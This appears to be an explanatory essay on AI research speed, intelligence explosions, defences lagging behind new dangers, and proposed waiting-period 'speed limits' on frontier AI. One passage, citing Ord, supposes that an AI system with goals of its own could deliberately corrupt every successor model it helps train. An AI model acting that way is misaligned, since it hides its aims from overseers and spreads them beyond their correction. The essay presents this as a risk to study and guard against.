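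Three of the four kinds of delay in this example serve a purpose. The exception is waiting on a desk, although officials sometimes use a queue to avoid a decision. Analysis exists to find mistakes, so it can be shortened as long as it still finds them. Consent depends on people understanding what they are agreeing to. AI can help by explaining a plan in plain language, but people still have to read the explanation and decide. An appeal has to come after the decision, and someone other than the original official has to hear it. AI could prepare both sides' arguments overnight, which would probably make appeals fairer for people who can't afford a lawyer.

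Even a few days of deliberation can matter a great deal. Robert Kennedy took part in the American government's discussions during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes his later view that if the group had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, they would have chosen a course "filled with far more risks". Better analysis might have helped them as much as more time, but they also used those days to change their minds and to let the Soviet leaders change theirs.

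It can be hard to tell in advance which delays are useful. A waiting period looks like waste in every case where nothing goes wrong. Governments could test a shorter one in some randomly chosen regions and count the errors, successful appeals and complaints that follow. This wouldn't work for rare disasters, because a safety check that prevents one accident in twenty years would look useless in almost any trial.

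### Dangers that arrive before their defences

A group of AI researchers and executives warned in September 2026 that an intelligence explosion could bring a year's worth of advances in weeks. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that the group included Geoffrey Hinton, whose research laid the foundations for modern AI, the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. They consider an explosion far from certain because shortages of computing power, diminishing returns or long training runs could prevent it. They wrote that "the window for action may close" if one did begin.

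MacAskill and Moorhouse warn of "asymmetric acceleration", in which technology speeds up while people and institutions don't. If everything sped up together, the speed would be harmless. Suppose research produces one dangerous technology every five years, and the defence against each arrives two years after it. The world is then exposed 40% of the time. If research becomes ten times as fast but defences still take two years, because someone has to manufacture and install them, a new dangerous technology arrives every six months and the world faces an average of four without a defence at once.

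Biological weapons are the most worrying example. Someone might soon use a computer to design a pathogen that spreads faster or resists treatment, but protection against it depends on vaccines, masks and equipment that factories have to make. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that without such preparations, a single release could kill most people on Earth. Defences can also be dangerous if some countries get them before others. A country with a working missile shield could attack a nuclear rival without fear of retaliation, so the rival might feel pressure to strike before the shield was finished.

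Errors would have less time to surface before the next generation of AI is built. If a flaw in an AI system takes eighteen months to become apparent, a company that builds a new generation every six months will have built three more by then, and one that builds a new generation every month will have built eighteen. Each may have helped to train the next, so the flaw could spread to all of them. Ord raises a worse possibility in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, that a single AI system with goals of its own could deliberately corrupt every successor it helps to make.

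People also can't look for harms they haven't thought of. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the follow-up by Narayanan and Kapoor, observes that many experts expected AI to manipulate elections, which hasn't happened, while the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers. Society found out about the companions only by living with them for a while, and faster research can't speed up that process.

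A lead of a few months could also turn into a large gap in power. If AI doubles in ability every year, a company three months ahead has AI that is 1.2 times as good as its rival's. If AI doubles every month, the same lead makes it 8 times as good. A large enough gap might let one company or government overpower the rest. Even dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. Amodei fears that a government with an army of autonomous drones would no longer need their cooperation. A legislature that takes years to regulate such an army might act too late.

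### Defence can speed up too

AI can find flaws in a program as easily for the program's owner as for an attacker. It found many of the flaws reported in OpenSSL in 2026. Attackers can't use a flaw once everyone has installed the fix, and old software contains a limited number of flaws. If defenders found most of them first, AI could make computers safer.

AI can find a software flaw in an hour and write the fix in another, but a hospital may then take months to install the fix because its scanners run on old software and it can't switch them off. Meanwhile, an attacker can study the fix to work out what was wrong, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. How much AI helps defenders in computer security therefore depends a good deal on the slow reorganisation that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

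Governments could also use AI to make better decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest building AI tools for forecasting, fact-checking and negotiation before an intelligence explosion begins. They also suggest removing rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use AI. Such tools might have shortened the AI Act's long wait for technical standards. They would have helped less in Geneva, unless they also helped reluctant governments see a bargain that served everyone's interests. Even with equally good AI advisers, each side in a conflict could still find that its best move was to arm faster.

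The balance between attack and defence will probably differ between fields. Defenders have the best chance where they can test and install their work as software and get access to new models before attackers do. Their chances are worse where protection means equipping millions of buildings or persuading many governments to agree. Developers could improve the odds by delaying dangerous capabilities until the defences are ready, which is part of the argument for slowing AI down.

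### A speed limit on the loop

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. The letter did not specify when anyone should use those means. Its request is easier to agree on than an immediate slowdown, and the means could take years to develop.

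Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that Amodei called for a slowdown in September and that several other heads of AI companies joined him. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and admit outside evaluators with much the same access as employees. The legislation would also limit the pace of AI development and set "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Amodei opposes a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

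The proposed speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research that makes future models more capable. The wait could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). The company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and is moving more than 100 staff to safety work (Constantin, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026).

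In Ord's terms, a waiting period sets a minimum generation time. Any minimum, even a single day, rules out growth to infinity by a fixed date. But a short one still allows enormous growth. If each round of improvement made AI 50% better and the research itself took no time at all, the waits alone would set these limits:

| Waiting period | Most rounds in a year | Most improvement in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
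| 14 days | 26 | about 38,000 times |
| 60 days | 6 | 11 times |
| 90 days | 4 | 5 times |

Today's rounds are much longer, so the wait has less effect for now. If a company takes five and a half months to develop each generation, waiting 14 days lengthens the round by about 8%, and waiting 90 days by about 54%. The actual delay would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. The rule would have a larger effect as AI development got faster, since 14 days would add almost half to a one-month round. Safety researchers could use the new model during the wait but capability researchers couldn't, which would give safety work a small head start in every round.

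Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit on 30 November. The Next Web reports that they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, and the limits would rise as safety improved. Unlike a waiting period, this would let companies move quickly when they had good safeguards, and could stop them for years if they didn't. It would require everyone to agree on how to measure ability and which safeguards count as adequate.

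Ord suggests that leading developers report their generation times. This would show how fast the loop was running, which regulators would need to know before choosing a waiting period, but it would not slow anything down. Ord also lists possible restrictions, including limits on how much capability may rise each month and compulsory pauses at certain levels.

### Too weak, too self-serving and too hard to measure

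The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude will be enough to reach the level he fears. Six 14-day waits would take 12 weeks, and six waits of the 60 to 90 days proposed for the law would take 12 to 18 months. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down slightly but ought to stop.

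Investors didn't seem to think the plan would cost Anthropic much either. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) relays a report that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. They may have risen for other reasons, or because investors liked the prospect of rules that would also bind its competitors.

Critics on the other side dislike that prospect. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules that govern it for its own benefit. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals have met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The criticism applies better to some parts of the plan than to others. Audits and resident evaluators cost a company with billions in revenue relatively little but could ruin a small rival, unless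 the rules exempt small companies. A waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier works against the leader, because it gives everyone else time to catch up.

Even popular rules may not become law soon. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that some members of the new Congress want strict regulation, but any bill has to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees a chance to address the main concerns without holding back innovation. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. An American law would also not bind Chinese developers. Amodei therefore wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips. These aims may conflict, since China has less reason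 to accept limits on its pace of AI development from a country trying to keep it behind.

All of these limits depend on measuring something that developers can change. OpenAI proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan of Anthropic replied that companies could easily game this measure and would turn to reinforcement learning, whose gains barely show up in perplexity. A limit on monthly progress also means little until people agree on a scale. If a chess program improves from 3,000 to 3,100 Elo points, its rating rises by 3% but its playing strength rises by 78%. A 10% monthly limit would therefore allow this improvement if progress were measured by rating, but not if it were measured by playing strength.

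A waiting period doesn't require measuring intelligence, but someone still has to decide which models advance the frontier and when their training ends. A company could release many small updates, none of which counted as a new frontier model, or keep training a model indefinitely so that the wait never began. Generation times are also hard to define, because research on one model overlaps with training of the next. Regulators could avoid much of this problem by asking when each training run started and ended, and when the resulting model first did research for its successor, instead of asking for a single number. Developers could report these dates without revealing how they trained the models.
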